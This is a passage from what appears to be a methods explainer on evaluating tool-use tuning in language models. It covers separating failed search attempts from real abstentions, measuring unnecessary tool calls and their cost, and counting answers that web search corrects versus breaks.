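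Some of the new abstentions may be failed attempts to search. Without tools, a tuned model might write a search query that is never run, or respond that it needs to look something up. These responses need a separate category, since they would disappear if the tools were restored. Running the prompt that requires an answer shows whether the model can still produce the fact. If the tuned model gets 45% right under that prompt, it has kept its knowledge and only become less likely to answer.

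The reasoning mode and effort setting must stay the same in all four cells. If the tuning data included reasoning traces, as data for agents often do, the difference before and after tuning still reflects both tool use and reasoning practice. A third version, tuned on the same traces with the tool calls and their results removed, would help separate the two. Like the refusal test, this test needs several copies with different random seeds.

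Results from two released products can't replace this comparison. Claude Sonnet 5 is better than Sonnet 4.6 at searching the web and working as an agent, but it answers slightly fewer AA-Omniscience questions correctly from memory. Tuning for tool use may have displaced some knowledge, but Anthropic had also flagged the second half of Sonnet 5's training run as unhealthy, and says this may partly explain the results. Claude Mythos 5, which is also a stronger agent, answered far more questions correctly from memory than either Sonnet model.

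### Unnecessary tool calls

Search is a waste if the model already knows the answer. The closed-book runs identify these questions, because a model that answers a question correctly in all five runs without tools almost certainly doesn't need to look it up. The unnecessary call rate is

*known questions on which the model calls a tool / all known questions*

Suppose a model can reliably answer 120 questions without searching, but searches on 90 of them when search is available. Its unnecessary call rate is 75%. Its search rate on questions it can't reliably answer alone matters too, and should be high. If the rate is 75% for both groups, whether the model searches doesn't depend on whether it needs to.

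In the running example, answering from memory without reasoning costs $0.006. If the model first writes a 200-token search call and reads 1,300 tokens of results, the cost rises to $0.015, before any charge for the search. The user also waits for the search and for a second call to the model. For a million easy questions a month, searching every time would cost an extra $9,000 a month.

Some calls that seem unnecessary are still useful, because the user may want a source or a fact may have changed since training. The test questions should include a few whose answers changed recently, so that the team doesn't reduce the call rate by training the model to answer from outdated knowledge.

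Search can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Comparing the results with and without search, question by question, shows how many answers search corrects and how many it makes wrong. If search corrects 60 answers out of 500 and makes 15 wrong, accuracy rises by nine points. The 15 new errors are still worth reading, because the model may have used a poor web page in place of a right answer it gave without search. A better choice of sources could correct such errors.

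Public question sets make search look better than it is, because their answers may be online. A few dozen new questions, written by someone who knows the product's subject, give a better estimate of how much search improves accuracy.
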